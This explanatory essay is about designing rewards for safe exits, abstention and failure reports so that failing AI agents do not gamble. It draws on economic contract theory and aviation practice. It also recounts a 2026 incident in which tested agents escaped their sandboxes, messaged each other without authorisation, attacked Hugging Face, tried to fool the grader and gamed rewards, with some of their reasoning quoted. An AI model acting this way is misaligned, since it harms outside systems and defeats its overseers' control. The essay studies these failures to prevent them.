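# Rewarding honest failure and abstention so that failing agents do not gamble

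## Why a failing agent gambles, and what a safe exit changes

A safe exit is any permitted way for an AI agent to end a task, or hand it over, without succeeding at it. AI agents are programs built on a language model that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers shape much of their behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the behaviour behind high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a short program that runs tests, another model, or a person. Many graders give 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so a careful attempt that fails, an honest admission of defeat, and a failed attempt that causes damage all earn 0.

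Suppose an agent under such a reward has used up most of its time, and honest work now has perhaps a 2% chance of succeeding. The agent has also found a reckless shortcut, such as overwriting a database that other people use, which gets past the grader 40% of the time. The expected reward is 0.40 for the shortcut, 0.02 for honest work and 0 for stopping, so the reward favors the shortcut. This ranking stays the same however much harm losing the database causes, because the reward doesn't include harm to other people. A gamble is an action like this, which may still earn a failing agent the reward but risks serious harm or breaks a rule.

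Earlier in the task, when honest work had a 90% chance of success, the same agent under the same reward had no reason to take the shortcut. Developers will therefore learn little about what an agent does when it is stuck by testing it on tasks it can do. Even if the grader caught every failed shortcut, the penalty for one would have to exceed two thirds of the reward for full success to make stopping better than gambling, and it would have to be larger still if the grader missed some. A safe exit instead rewards the agent for stopping. In this example, an exit reward above 0.40 makes stopping the best choice, even if the grader never recognises a shortcut.

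Training can produce this result even if the agent never calculates the expected rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, scores each sampled answer against the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose it samples eight attempts at a task with no honest solution: six fail, one stops and explains why, and one cheats and passes. If passing earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 0.125. The cheat is 0.875 above the average, while the explained stop is 0.125 below it, the same as the six failures. The update therefore makes cheating more likely and honest stopping less likely. An exit reward of 0.5 would raise the stop above the average too. A cheat that passed would still score higher, and stopping earns more over many rounds only because cheats pass 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.4.

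Economists see the same pattern in firms close to bankruptcy and call it gambling for resurrection. Suppose a firm owes 100 and has assets worth 80. If it closes today, the lenders receive 80 and the owners nothing. A risky project would turn the assets into 130 with probability 0.3 and into 20 otherwise. The average is 53, so the project destroys 27 of value. The owners still prefer it because they collect 30 if it succeeds, and limited liability protects them from further loss if it fails, just as the floor of zero protects the agent. The lenders' average falls from 80 to 44. The textbook example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when insolvent institutions put government-insured deposits into speculative lending.

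### Three reasons to stop

An impossible task has no legitimate solution, so any recorded success means the agent broke a rule or used a trick. Such tasks turn up by accident. In a technical report of August 2026, OpenAI described a training run in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access. The agent reasoned at length, then tried and failed to break into one of its few tools to get online. OpenAI says training runs are now so large that unstable infrastructure and small misconfigurations make it difficult to ensure that every problem has its intended solution.

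The task may also be solvable but beyond this particular agent's ability. Someone who reads in the agent's report that the task is impossible is likely to drop it, when they could have given it to someone more capable had the agent reported only that it failed. An agent often cannot tell whether the task is impossible or just beyond its own ability, since a long run of failures is evidence for both. Its developers may not know either, because a task that no model has ever solved could be impossible or merely hard.

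Danger is a different kind of reason to stop, since it can arise even when the agent is on course to succeed. The next step may require access that nobody granted, or may put other people's systems at risk. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports the view of Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, that an assessment made at the start of a long task goes out of date as the agent acquires new capabilities. He argues that each change should prompt a new look at which tools the agent can use and whether the task should continue. An exit reward alone is least effective here. If the dangerous route succeeds nine times in ten, the exit reward has to exceed 0.9 to compete with it, and few agents would work on the task if they could earn that much by quitting. The decision to stop therefore has to depend mostly on a rule or on a person with the authority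 to decide.

### What a designer can offer

The most direct design rewards abstention (declining to answer or act) or a failure report saying that the agent did not or cannot complete the task, and why. Partial credit makes the reward rise with the share of the task done properly, so an agent 70% of the way through has something to lose by gambling. An escalation channel lets the agent pass the problem to a human or an independent reviewer, who takes over the task. Satisficing sets the target at a good enough result instead of the best possible one, so fewer agents fall short and none gain by exceeding it.

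All of these can go wrong in two ways. The first is a false stop, in which an agent exits a task it could have completed legitimately. An exit reward of 0.5 attracts an agent whose chance of honest success is 0.45, and training may spread the habit of exiting to tasks where the chance was far better. The second is a strategic claim of failure, in which an agent that could do the work reports that it cannot, to collect the exit reward, save effort or conceal what it can do. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such a claim would hide the abilities the testers wanted to measure.

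### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were being tested on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", arbitrary data that proves the break-in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do and ran the test without the safeguards of its public products. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI said it had trained this model to improve persistence and collaboration between agents, among other capabilities.

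The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July and disclosed its part in the attack two days later. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI.

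OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns that contributed to the incident: reward hacking (earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend), persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It discusses persistence under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit". Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that percentage counts each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

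The unsolved tasks are not necessarily the impossible ones, however. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. If that share holds for tasks, at least 269 have no legitimate solution, well over the 198 that went unsolved. Models must then have recorded successes on 70 or more of these tasks. They could have used some other flaw or a trick, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted either because it checked only the flag, not how the model got it.

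We would expect the activity to be concentrated on unsolved tasks if agents gamble when honest work has stopped working. But an agent that can't solve its task also keeps going until its budget runs out, so it has far longer to stumble on the message board than one that finishes. We can't tell these explanations apart from the figures. OpenAI found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did, and some agents had budgets far beyond anything in its public products. A tighter budget might have prevented much of the activity, even without a safe exit.

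OpenAI describes a more telling case from training. An agent had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that such probing had become more frequent as the run went on. This is a real instance of the GRPO example, whatever method OpenAI used. When a task has no honest route to success, training has only dishonest attempts to reinforce.

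OpenAI has announced a remedy that follows from this. It says its agents should ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is corrupted, broken or impossible, and it is expanding its use of graders that reward them for doing so. The announcement doesn't give the size of the reward or any results.

### What the agents believed about the scorer

OpenAI's technical report presents the break-in chiefly as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues emphasize what the agents believed about the grader. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They hesitated to rely on this method because their instructions said they would fail if they used any approach but the intended one, and because some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would search their transcripts to see how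 they had got the flag. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not built that check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. Instead, hundreds of agents worked for days on ways to fool the check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

The evidence for this reading is good but not conclusive. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its peak hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When Wijk and colleagues limited the classification to one main motive per agent, about 60% fell under the scorer and roughly 30% under solutions and records. The AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the attack, made these classifications, and the investigators had no time to inspect them closely. The two explanations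 are also closer than they first appear. OpenAI reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag, and that they "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

The agents believed that honest work, the flag and stopping would all fail, and that only deceiving the scorer might succeed. The agent with the database ranked its options the same way, but these agents' ranking rested on a false picture of the grader. An agent can weigh an exit reward against these options only if it knows about the reward and believes it will receive it. Agents that had already seen a flag by illegitimate means called themselves "poisoned" and expected to be disqualified whatever they did next, so an exit open only to agents with a clean record would have offered them nothing.

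Some agents in the transcripts weighed risks in a way that comes close to this arithmetic. Other agents urged one poisoned agent, which still had a very large budget, to end its own run for an experiment on the scorer. It agreed, reasoning that it had little to lose: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A different agent had a good chance of passing, as it was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag it held. It considered a riskier trick but dropped the plan minutes before submitting, because it judged that the danger to its own result outweighed the likely gain. These are two anecdotes from a very large body of transcripts, which Wijk and colleagues searched mostly with AI help, and they cannot show how common such reasoning was.

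### Whether an exit would have prevented it

Neither investigation tested a safe exit, and their evidence on whether one would help is mixed. In its favour, many of the agents were already very confident that their task was impossible, so they needed a worthwhile way to respond rather than training to recognise the situation.

But the agents were also working for each other, not only for their own scores. Among the 100 agents from the peak hour, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. Several gave up their own runs to produce information for the rest. An exit reward gives an agent credit for ending its own task, and it is unclear how much it would influence an agent that has moved on to another agent's task. Seeing peers take part also seems to have weakened agents' objections. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended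 scope and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

An escalation channel might also have gone unused. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Some saw no way to report, which suggests that a channel would have helped, but another reasoned that reporting was not its task, which suggests that a channel would not have helped. What the agents had been told about stopping is not public either. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's report omits the prompt.

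Plain instructions may also have been able to prevent much of the behavior that a safe exit is meant to prevent. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold, without any reward for stopping, when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of a public product, which tell it to stay within bounds.

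The July runs were evaluations, and evaluation scores don't change a model. Any inclination the agents had to press on came from earlier training, which had rewarded persistence and, at times, breaking the rules. An exit offered for the first time in July would have had to work against the effects of that training, which is a reason to build exits into training, as OpenAI now proposes. The direct test would be to run the same model on the same tasks with a rewarded way to stop, but OpenAI ended all training and use of the model on 25 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not query it.

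## How much a safe exit should pay

An exit reward has to be high enough that stopping beats gambling, and low enough that the agent still prefers honest work on the tasks it can do. Suppose the grader credits a gamble as a success with probability *g*, and catches it with probability *d* and charges a penalty *L*. The remaining gambles fail unnoticed and earn 0, so a gamble is worth *g* − *dL* on average. Honest work succeeds with probability *h* and costs the agent *k*, for instance through a penalty on the computation it uses, which makes it worth *h* − *k*. The exit reward *e* then has a usable range:

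*g* − *dL* < *e* < *h* − *k*

The upper limit changes during a task. If an agent starts with a good chance of success, *h* falls as its attempts fail, and the agent stops once *h* − *k* drops below *e*.

In the example of the agent with the database, *g* is 0.4 and there is no penalty, so *e* must exceed 0.4. The agent then abandons every task on which honest work is worth less than 0.4, including tasks it would have finished a third of the time. If the value of honest work were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across its tasks, it would abandon 40% of them. Now suppose the grader catches half of all gambles and subtracts 0.6 for each one it catches. The gamble is then worth 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. An exit reward of 0.15 exceeds that, so the agent abandons only 15% of its tasks.

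Without the exit, the agent would have gambled on every task lost in the first case, because the gamble was worth 0.4 and honest work was worth less. With the exit, it stops instead. Detection leads it to work honestly on many of these tasks, since an agent whose honest chances are worth 0.3 does better by working than by taking a gamble worth 0.1 or an exit worth 0.15.

These figures also assume that the grader catches only gambles that would have failed anyway. A check that caught half of all gambles, including half of those that would have passed, would also cut *g* to 0.2. The gamble would then be worth −0.1, so stopping would be better even with no exit reward. To catch a gamble that produces the right answer, a grader must check how the agent got it, which the ExploitGym grader did not do.

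When the gamble is worth more than honest work, no exit reward makes the agent do the work. If honest work is worth 0.35 and the gamble 0.4, an exit reward above 0.4 makes the agent stop, and anything lower leaves it gambling. The designer has to catch more gambles or raise *h* by giving the agent better tools or more time. With the detection described above, the gamble's value falls to 0.1, and the exit reward can be anything between 0.1 and 0.35.

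Even if each task has a workable range of exit rewards, no single reward may work for the whole set. Suppose one task has a shortcut worth 0.5, and another is so hard that honest work on it is worth only 0.3. A single exit reward would have to be above 0.5 to deter the shortcut and below 0.3 to keep the agent working on the hard task. A designer who can sort the tasks in advance can set different rewards. Otherwise, the shortcut worth the most determines the minimum exit reward for every task, so it is the one to close first.

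### Gambling first and exiting afterwards

The range assumes that the agent chooses between the gamble and the exit. On many tasks, it could try the shortcut and, if that fails, file a failure report and collect *e*. The gamble is then worth *g* + (1 − *g*)*e*. With *g* at 0.4 and *e* at 0.5, that comes to 0.7, compared with 0.5 for stopping straight away. So the exit prevents no gambles, and raising its reward doesn't help, because the gamble is worth more than *e* for every *e* below 1.

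The agent must therefore lose the exit reward by gambling, and it can only lose it if the grader notices. Suppose a caught gamble forfeits *e* and also costs *L*, while a failed gamble that escapes notice still collects *e*. Gambling first is then worth *g* + (1 − *g* − *d*)*e* − *dL*, and stopping straight away is better when

*e* > (*g* − *dL*) / (*g* + *d*)

With no detection, the right-hand side is 1, so no exit reward below the reward for full success is enough. If *g* is 0.4, *e* is 0.5 and there is no penalty beyond the forfeit, the grader has to catch more than 40% of all gambles, or two thirds of those that fail. If *d* is 0.5 and *L* is 0.6, the minimum exit reward is 0.11, so the exit reward of 0.15 is still enough.

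An agent that tries honestly and fails should still be able to collect the exit reward *e*. The upper limit of *h* − *k* holds only if the exit closes once the agent starts work. If the exit stays open, an honest attempt is worth *h* + (1 − *h*)*e* − *k*, which beats an immediate exit whenever *h*(1 − *e*) > *k*. With *e* at 0.5 and *k* at 0.05, the agent keeps trying as long as its chance of success is above 10%. If starting work forfeited the exit, it would need a chance above 55%. So a fairly generous exit need not cause many false stops, provided it stays open until the end of an honest attempt and the agent has enough budget left to write the report. The designer still has to tell honest failures from failed gambles, using the audits discussed later.

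### Paying for early warning

Economists have also studied this design problem for employees. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, ask how a firm can get its staff to admit that a project is heading for failure. They begin with the film producer Samuel Goldwyn, who after a run of flops told his staff to say what was wrong with him and his studio, "even if it means losing your job."

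In their model, a worker chooses between high and low effort, which the manager cannot observe. The worker then privately learns the project's probability of success, which high effort tends to raise, and reports it to the manager, who decides whether to cancel. Both care only about their average payoff, and the worker's pay cannot fall below a fixed floor.

The best contract between a manager and a worker pays most for success, less for a warning that leads to cancellation, and least for a failure that came without warning. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, the payment for the warning equals the chance of success below which the manager wants to cancel. A payment of 0.3 therefore gets the worker to give up exactly when the chance of success falls below 30%. The manager doesn't need to know this chance, because she can leave the decision to the worker and get the same result. An AI agent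 with a safe exit faces the same decision, so its designer can set the exit reward in the same way, by choosing the chance of success below which the agent should stop.

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the manager need not pay extra for a warning she uses only to prepare, say by licensing a rival technology in case the project fails. The project still runs to the end, so she can base all pay on the outcome, and the worker gains nothing by either hiding bad news or reporting it. Levitt and Snyder can assume that an indifferent worker tells the truth. A developer could similarly ask an agent for its chances midway and grade the finished task as usual. But reinforcement learning doesn't push an indifferent agent towards honesty, so the developer would have to add a small reward for accurate estimates.

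Cancelling projects weakens the worker's incentive to make an effort. Part of the reward for careful work comes from rescuing projects that would otherwise have failed. If the worker can collect a fixed payment for any project below the cutoff, raising a project's chance of success from 10% to 20% earns nothing extra when the cutoff is above 20%.

For example, suppose that careless work leaves the chance of success equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.50, and that careful work raises the average to 0.67 (the density is 2*x* at each probability *x*). With a reward of 1 for success and no exit, careful work adds 0.17 to the expected reward. Under Levitt and Snyder's formula, an exit reward of 0.25 reduces this gain to 0.14, and an exit reward of 0.5 reduces it to 0.08. If the effort of working carefully lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1, careful work is worthwhile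 with the smaller exit reward but not with the larger one. This is another reason to make gambling less rewarding before raising the exit reward to compete with it.

An employer can restore the incentive by paying more for success. In this example, a cutoff of 0.5 would require doubling both the pay for success and the exit payment, and Levitt and Snyder count the larger wage bill as the cost of early warning. An AI developer doesn't bear that cost, because training rewards aren't money, but the exit payment still weakens the incentive to work wherever the agent has a reason to avoid effort. A developer who doubles the rewards to offset this must also double the penalty for a caught gamble, or detection will deter gambling only half as well.

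Levitt and Snyder also show that some cancellation is always better than none. Effort makes little difference to projects that are almost certain to fail, so a low exit reward gets them cancelled while barely reducing effort. A designer who is unsure how large to make the reward can therefore start low, as long as it still exceeds the value of the gamble.

Levitt and Snyder also conclude that the manager should commit to letting some losing projects run. If success gains as much as failure loses, a project breaks even at a 50% chance of success, but the best cutoff is lower. Cancelling a project with a 49% chance gains almost nothing, while the higher cutoff weakens effort on every project. This conclusion needs more care with AI agents, because the worst the worker in the model can do is be idle or keep quiet. The worker cannot gamble on a failing project. If an agent with poor odds might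 act recklessly, letting it continue is riskier than the model implies, and the best cutoff is higher.

Of the other assumptions, indifference to risk fits trained agents better than people, because reinforcement learning pushes up the average reward. The developer can largely choose the minimum reward, since no law limits how negative it can be. The assumption that the agent knows its own chances of success is much less safe. An agent with a true chance of 0.1 that estimates it at 0.6 will turn down an exit reward of 0.5. Researchers have measured the same problem in more detail in models deciding whether to answer a question.

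In Levitt and Snyder's model, cancelling a project weakens the agent's incentive to work because nobody finds out whether the project would have succeeded. They note that a manager could come arbitrarily close to the ideal outcome by letting a tiny random share of doomed projects run anyway and paying enormous sums for any that succeed. Firms can rarely do this, but a developer can save the state of a task and run it again. Under GRPO, the other attempts at the same task already provide this check. If three of eight attempts succeed honestly, an exit in the same group was probably a false stop. Enormous rewards would still be a mistake, because they would also go to any gamble that the grader credited.

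Proof that a task will fail is worth more than a bare report of failure. Kuvalekar and Ravi (2018), in *When and How to Reward Bad News*, study an agent who divides his time between looking for proof that a project will work and proof that it won't, as a mathematician might look for either a proof or a counterexample. The agent draws a wage while he searches, and the employer can fire him at any time. They find that the employer should pay either nothing for proof of failure or as much as for proof of success. This result depends on the wage, which most AI agents don't receive, so it shouldn't decide the size of an exit reward. But it suggests that an agent that proves a task impossible could earn almost as much as one that completes its task, while an agent that merely reports failure earns much less. Kuvalekar and Ravi don't consider agents who fabricate bad news or sabotage the project,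 so a designer who offered such a large reward would have to check the proof.

### What severance pay adds

Like a stuck agent, a CEO who is wrong for the job is often the first to know and has good reason to stay quiet. *CEO Replacement under Private Information* (Inderst and Müller, 2009) models a board that must get its CEO to reveal this. The CEO can work hard or shirk for a private benefit. A CEO who works hard then privately learns how well he suits the firm, while one who shirks always turns out to be a bad match. Everyone is risk-neutral, and the CEO's pay for staying depends on the firm's cash flow but cannot exceed it.

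Severance pay gives a badly matched CEO a reason to leave, but a CEO who never tried can collect it too. The pay for staying must therefore exceed severance by enough to make hard work worthwhile. If shirking is worth 0.1 to the CEO and a hard-working CEO keeps the job 80% of the time, the difference must average at least 0.125. Raising severance therefore means raising the pay for staying as well, which gives a badly matched CEO more reason to stay. As a result, the board accepts fewer departures than would be ideal.

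An AI agent can collect its exit reward without trying. Suppose that early in training an agent solves 40% of its tasks, earning 1 for each and nothing for the rest. If the exit reward is 0.5, the agent earns more by exiting every task immediately than by attempting every task and never exiting. It would earn even more by exiting only the tasks it can't solve, but it first has to learn to recognise them. This favours a low exit reward at the start of training, or one that the agent receives only after a real attempt.

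Such contracts can lead to too few exits or too many, depending on the details. *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019) describes a model in which a CEO's private information, combined with the need to motivate the CEO later, can lead the board to dismiss the CEO too often. A designer should therefore not rely on Inderst and Müller's result to prevent false stops.

How pay for staying depends on performance matters as much as the severance. In Inderst and Müller's model, the cheapest contract pays the CEO nothing if cash flow is below a threshold and the entire cash flow if it is above. A good CEO stays because they expect to reach the threshold, while a bad one expects to earn nothing and leaves for a modest payment. The abstract of the published version, *CEO Replacement Under Private Information* (Inderst and Mueller, 2010), says that making it costly for bad CEOs to continue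 may work better than simply rewarding them for quitting.

Such a steep contract also rewards a CEO whose results are just below the threshold for falsifying the accounts. Inderst and Müller therefore add a cost of falsification, and the CEO's pay can rise no faster than that cost. Better accounting raises the cost, so the board can use a steeper contract and get the same departures with less severance. Similarly, the exit reward falls from 0.4 to 0.15 once the grader catches half the gambles. Vladimirov argues in *Contract Length and Severance Pay* that severance can itself discourage managers from dressing up results or concealing information to keep their jobs, although it makes them more expensive to replace.

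Inderst and Müller warn that once a board wants its CEO gone, it is tempted to add to the agreed severance, and a CEO who expects this has less reason to work hard. This matters less for AI because a training program usually fixes the reward in code before the attempt begins, so the agent can't hold out for more.

Steep pay is the part of Inderst and Müller's model that carries over least well, because their CEO can falsify results but cannot take extra risks. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* considers an agent who can take such risks. The employer in that model would like to use steep pay for weak results but has to settle for a reward that rises in a straight line. All-or-nothing grading is about as steep as pay can be, so this result is an argument for giving partial credit to agents that can gamble.

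### When failure proves a gamble

*The prevention of excess managerial risk taking* (Van Wesep and Wang, 2014) studies executives whose poor results tempt them to take bad risks in the hope of still meeting a target. This is the closest match to the problem of failing agents. Severance pay can prevent such gambles, but only if the firm pays it for mediocre results and withholds it after a disaster ("complete failure should nullify any payments"), so that it doesn't insure executives against a gamble that fails.

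*The Prevention of Excess Managerial Risk Taking (Digest Summary)* (Schweizer, 2013) explains that the rule relies on a strong assumption: failure in the model can only come from undesirable risk-taking, so it proves that the manager gambled. This doesn't hold for AI agents, because an honest agent with an impossible task also fails completely. Cancelling the exit reward after every failure would take it from the agents it was meant for. A designer has to look instead for traces that only a gamble leaves, such as a deleted database, an altered test file or a connection to a forbidden network.

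Severance without such a condition can have the opposite effect. In *Executive Pay, Innovation, and Risk-Taking*, severance is meant to make overcautious executives bolder. The two results are compatible because severance encourages executives to bet if they keep it after a failed bet, and discourages them if they would lose it.

The threat of forfeiture stops working on an agent that has already lost the exit reward, because it has nothing left to protect. In *Risking Other People's Money*, DeMarzo, Livdan and Tchistyi (2014) find the same problem in a model of managers who can shirk and can also raise short-term profits by exposing the firm to a small risk of disaster. To prevent shirking, the contract has to reduce a manager's prospects after poor results, so managers who do badly enough take the risk of disaster even under the best possible contract. They find that a large bonus for surviving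 helps if the firm can tell afterwards that gambling would have ruined it, but the weakest performers lose their claim to the bonus and still gamble. The "poisoned" agents in the Hugging Face incident were in much the same position.

A smaller reward for admitting a gamble would give such an agent a reason to stop. Levitt and Snyder point out that honor codes often punish people less if they come forward, and that courts usually give lighter sentences for guilty pleas. With *g* at 0.4 and an exit reward of 0.5 for a clean record, the reward for an admission has to stay below about 0.17, or the agent would do better to gamble first and admit it afterwards than to stop straight away. With a reward of 0.1 for an admission, gambling first is worth 0.46. The agent could still hide the gamble and claim the full 0.5. If it loses the exit reward and receives a penalty of 0.6 when caught, it does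 better to admit the gamble only when checks expose more than about 36% of such false claims.

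## What happens when people are paid or protected for admitting failure

Levitt and Snyder's contract and the severance models are theoretical. Evidence on how people respond to such offers comes from laboratory games, executive pay, aviation and exams, and not all of it concerns people who are failing.

### Paying for early failure

Unlike the designer of a safe exit, employers who want innovation want people to take more risks. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one. Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time, and the new one has a 35% chance of always working and otherwise never works. Trying the new method first lowers the expected number of successes in the first period from 0.5 to 0.35. But the worker then knows which method to use, which raises the expected number in the second period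 from 0.5 to 0.675. The total is 1.025, compared with 1 for using the familiar method twice.

A worker who earns a share of each success gains very little from trying a new method, so a small extra effort or a dislike of risk is enough to deter him. Manso concludes that the best contract for encouraging experimentation tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. A worker who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails, because early success suggests that the worker used the familiar method.

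In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea with a computer game in which each subject ran a lemonade stand for 20 periods. A letter from the previous manager recommended a recipe and a high price for selling in the business district. The most profitable location was by a school, but only with a very different recipe and a low price. Some subjects received a fixed wage, some received half of all their profits, and some had an "exploration contract" that paid half of their profits from the last 10 periods only. Two more groups had the exploration contract, but their game would end after 10 periods if profits up to then were below 800 francs, the game's currency. In one of these groups, anyone whose game ended early received a "golden parachute" of 250 francs.

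| Pay scheme | Subjects | Choices outside the business district, first 10 periods | Subjects at the school in the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Exploration contract | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Exploration contract with threat | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Exploration contract with threat and parachute | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The parachute was worth a little over a third of what success paid. Subjects making 140 francs a period, the exploration group's average at the end of the game, would earn 700 francs over the last 10 periods. The parachute's effect is less certain than it looks in the table, because the last column leaves out subjects whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso compared all the subjects after the first 10 periods, the parachute had made no significant difference to how many had found the school. It did increase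 exploration during those periods, but the increase was barely significant (p = 0.0495).

These schemes encourage useful risk-taking, so they don't show that paying for failure reduces gambling. If anything, subjects with the parachute took more risks than those under the bare threat. Choosing a bad location broke no rule and harmed nobody outside the game. The threat made people cautious because they could reach 800 francs without leaving the business district, and Ederer and Manso note that their prediction depends on this. A failing agent's situation differs because its familiar methods have stopped working. If nobody could have made 800 francs in the business district, the same threat would have given subjects a reason to try somewhere new.

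Manso's contract also depends on the agent having a chance to succeed later, which it no longer has at the end of its budget. An agent graded only on its final result already faces no penalty for failing along the way, much like the subjects with the exploration contract, but it may still gamble at the end.

Tolerating failure can also encourage people to do nothing. In a second game, 30 subjects chose in each of two periods between staying at home, a mountain with a 50% chance of gold, and an unexplored mountain that yielded gold either every time or never. When the unexplored mountain had a 35% chance of having gold, 24 subjects tried it first under an exploration contract, which paid only for the second period, compared with 9 under ordinary pay for performance, which paid for both. When the chance was 5%, 17 subjects stayed at home in the first period under the exploration contract, and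 none did under pay for performance. The employer's expected profit in that case was about 59 under the exploration contract and 76 under pay for performance.

### Severance pay in real firms

Evidence from real firms also links payment for failure with more risk-taking. *Are Ex Ante CEO Severance Pay Contracts Consistent with Efficient Contracting?* reports that CEOs take more risk when they have larger severance agreed in advance. It interprets this as a sign that severance works as intended, by encouraging CEOs to invest in risky projects that are worth more than they cost. But it also finds that CEOs at greater risk of dismissal have larger severance, so some of the extra risk-taking may come from the kind of firm rather than the contract. The model in *Executive Pay, Innovation, and Risk-Taking* suggests that severance could increase risk-taking by giving executives more reason than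 stock options do to pursue ideas that will probably fail.

Research by Kareen Brown, an accounting professor, suggests that severance agreements may also make CEOs more honest about their results. Brock University's *Paid to leave and paid for honesty* offers two explanations. CEOs with these agreements may have worried less about losing their jobs over weak performance, or they may have worried more about losing the severance, since a company that catches a CEO manipulating the results can fire the CEO "for cause" and pay no severance.

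The difference matters to a designer because the second explanation holds only if someone checks the accounts. This comes closest, of the evidence from firms, to showing that an exit reward reduces cheating. But the firms chose these contracts themselves, and those that offer severance may differ from the rest in other ways.

### An exit that pilots rarely take

If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up as it nears the runway, the approach is unstable, and airline policy is for the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Many airlines promise not to blame pilots who do this.

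Pilots seldom go around, or break off a landing approach, even when the approach is unstable. According to the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews break off only about 3% of those. The foundation calls failure to go around the number one risk factor in approach and landing accidents.

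Almost all of those 3,880 landings must end safely, or accidents would be far more common. Unlike the agent with the database, a pilot who continues can therefore expect to succeed. A go-around takes time and fuel, and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* warns that it also carries risks. A no-blame policy removes a penalty for stopping but adds no reward. On the scale used for exit rewards, it raises the value of stopping from below 0 to about 0, while continuing is worth nearly 1.

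Airlines therefore depend on their go-around rule, but crews mostly don't follow it. *Go Around Decision Making & Execution Project* (2017), a paper the foundation presented to a regional safety group, describes the study as research into the psychology of intentional non-compliance, so ignorance of the rule is probably not the main cause.

AIN's *The Case for Go-arounds* (2017), an aviation trade press article, reports that the study found problems with both pilots' decisions and managers' oversight of go-arounds. It also says the study supports adding a decision point to help pilots' judgement. This could help because a crew that says nothing at present continues towards the runway.

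We can't tell from the 3% figure whether no-blame policies help, because it covers the whole industry and doesn't compare airlines with and without such a policy. But it illustrates why a designer should measure how often agents stop when they ought to. An airline that counted only its go-arounds couldn't tell whether a low number meant that its pilots were flying well or that they were ignoring warnings.

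### Immunity for pilots who report

Pilots have more reason to use the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets people in US aviation report their own mistakes and other hazards. *NASA ASRS Reports*, published by the American pilots' association AOPA, traces the system to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that the parties involved in aviation weren't sharing information. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invites pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to send their reports to NASA, the US space agency. The FAA makes the rules and can punish people who break them, so it has promised not to seek the reports. It also promises not to use them for enforcement, except in cases of crimes and accidents, and says confidentiality has not been breached under NASA's management.

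Confidentiality stops a report from being used against the person who files it. The program also gives pilots an incentive to file, and no-blame go-around policies offer nothing comparable. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it promptly. The law firm Shackelford, describing an earlier version of the rules, says that pilots had to file within 10 days and that the finding of a violation still stood. AOPA says that pilots often file a report to get the waiver.

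The waiver has limits, however. NASA says that the violation must be inadvertent and that the FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. Accidents and criminal acts don't qualify. These limits address the problem of gambling first and confessing afterwards, because a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose can't count on the waiver to avoid a penalty.

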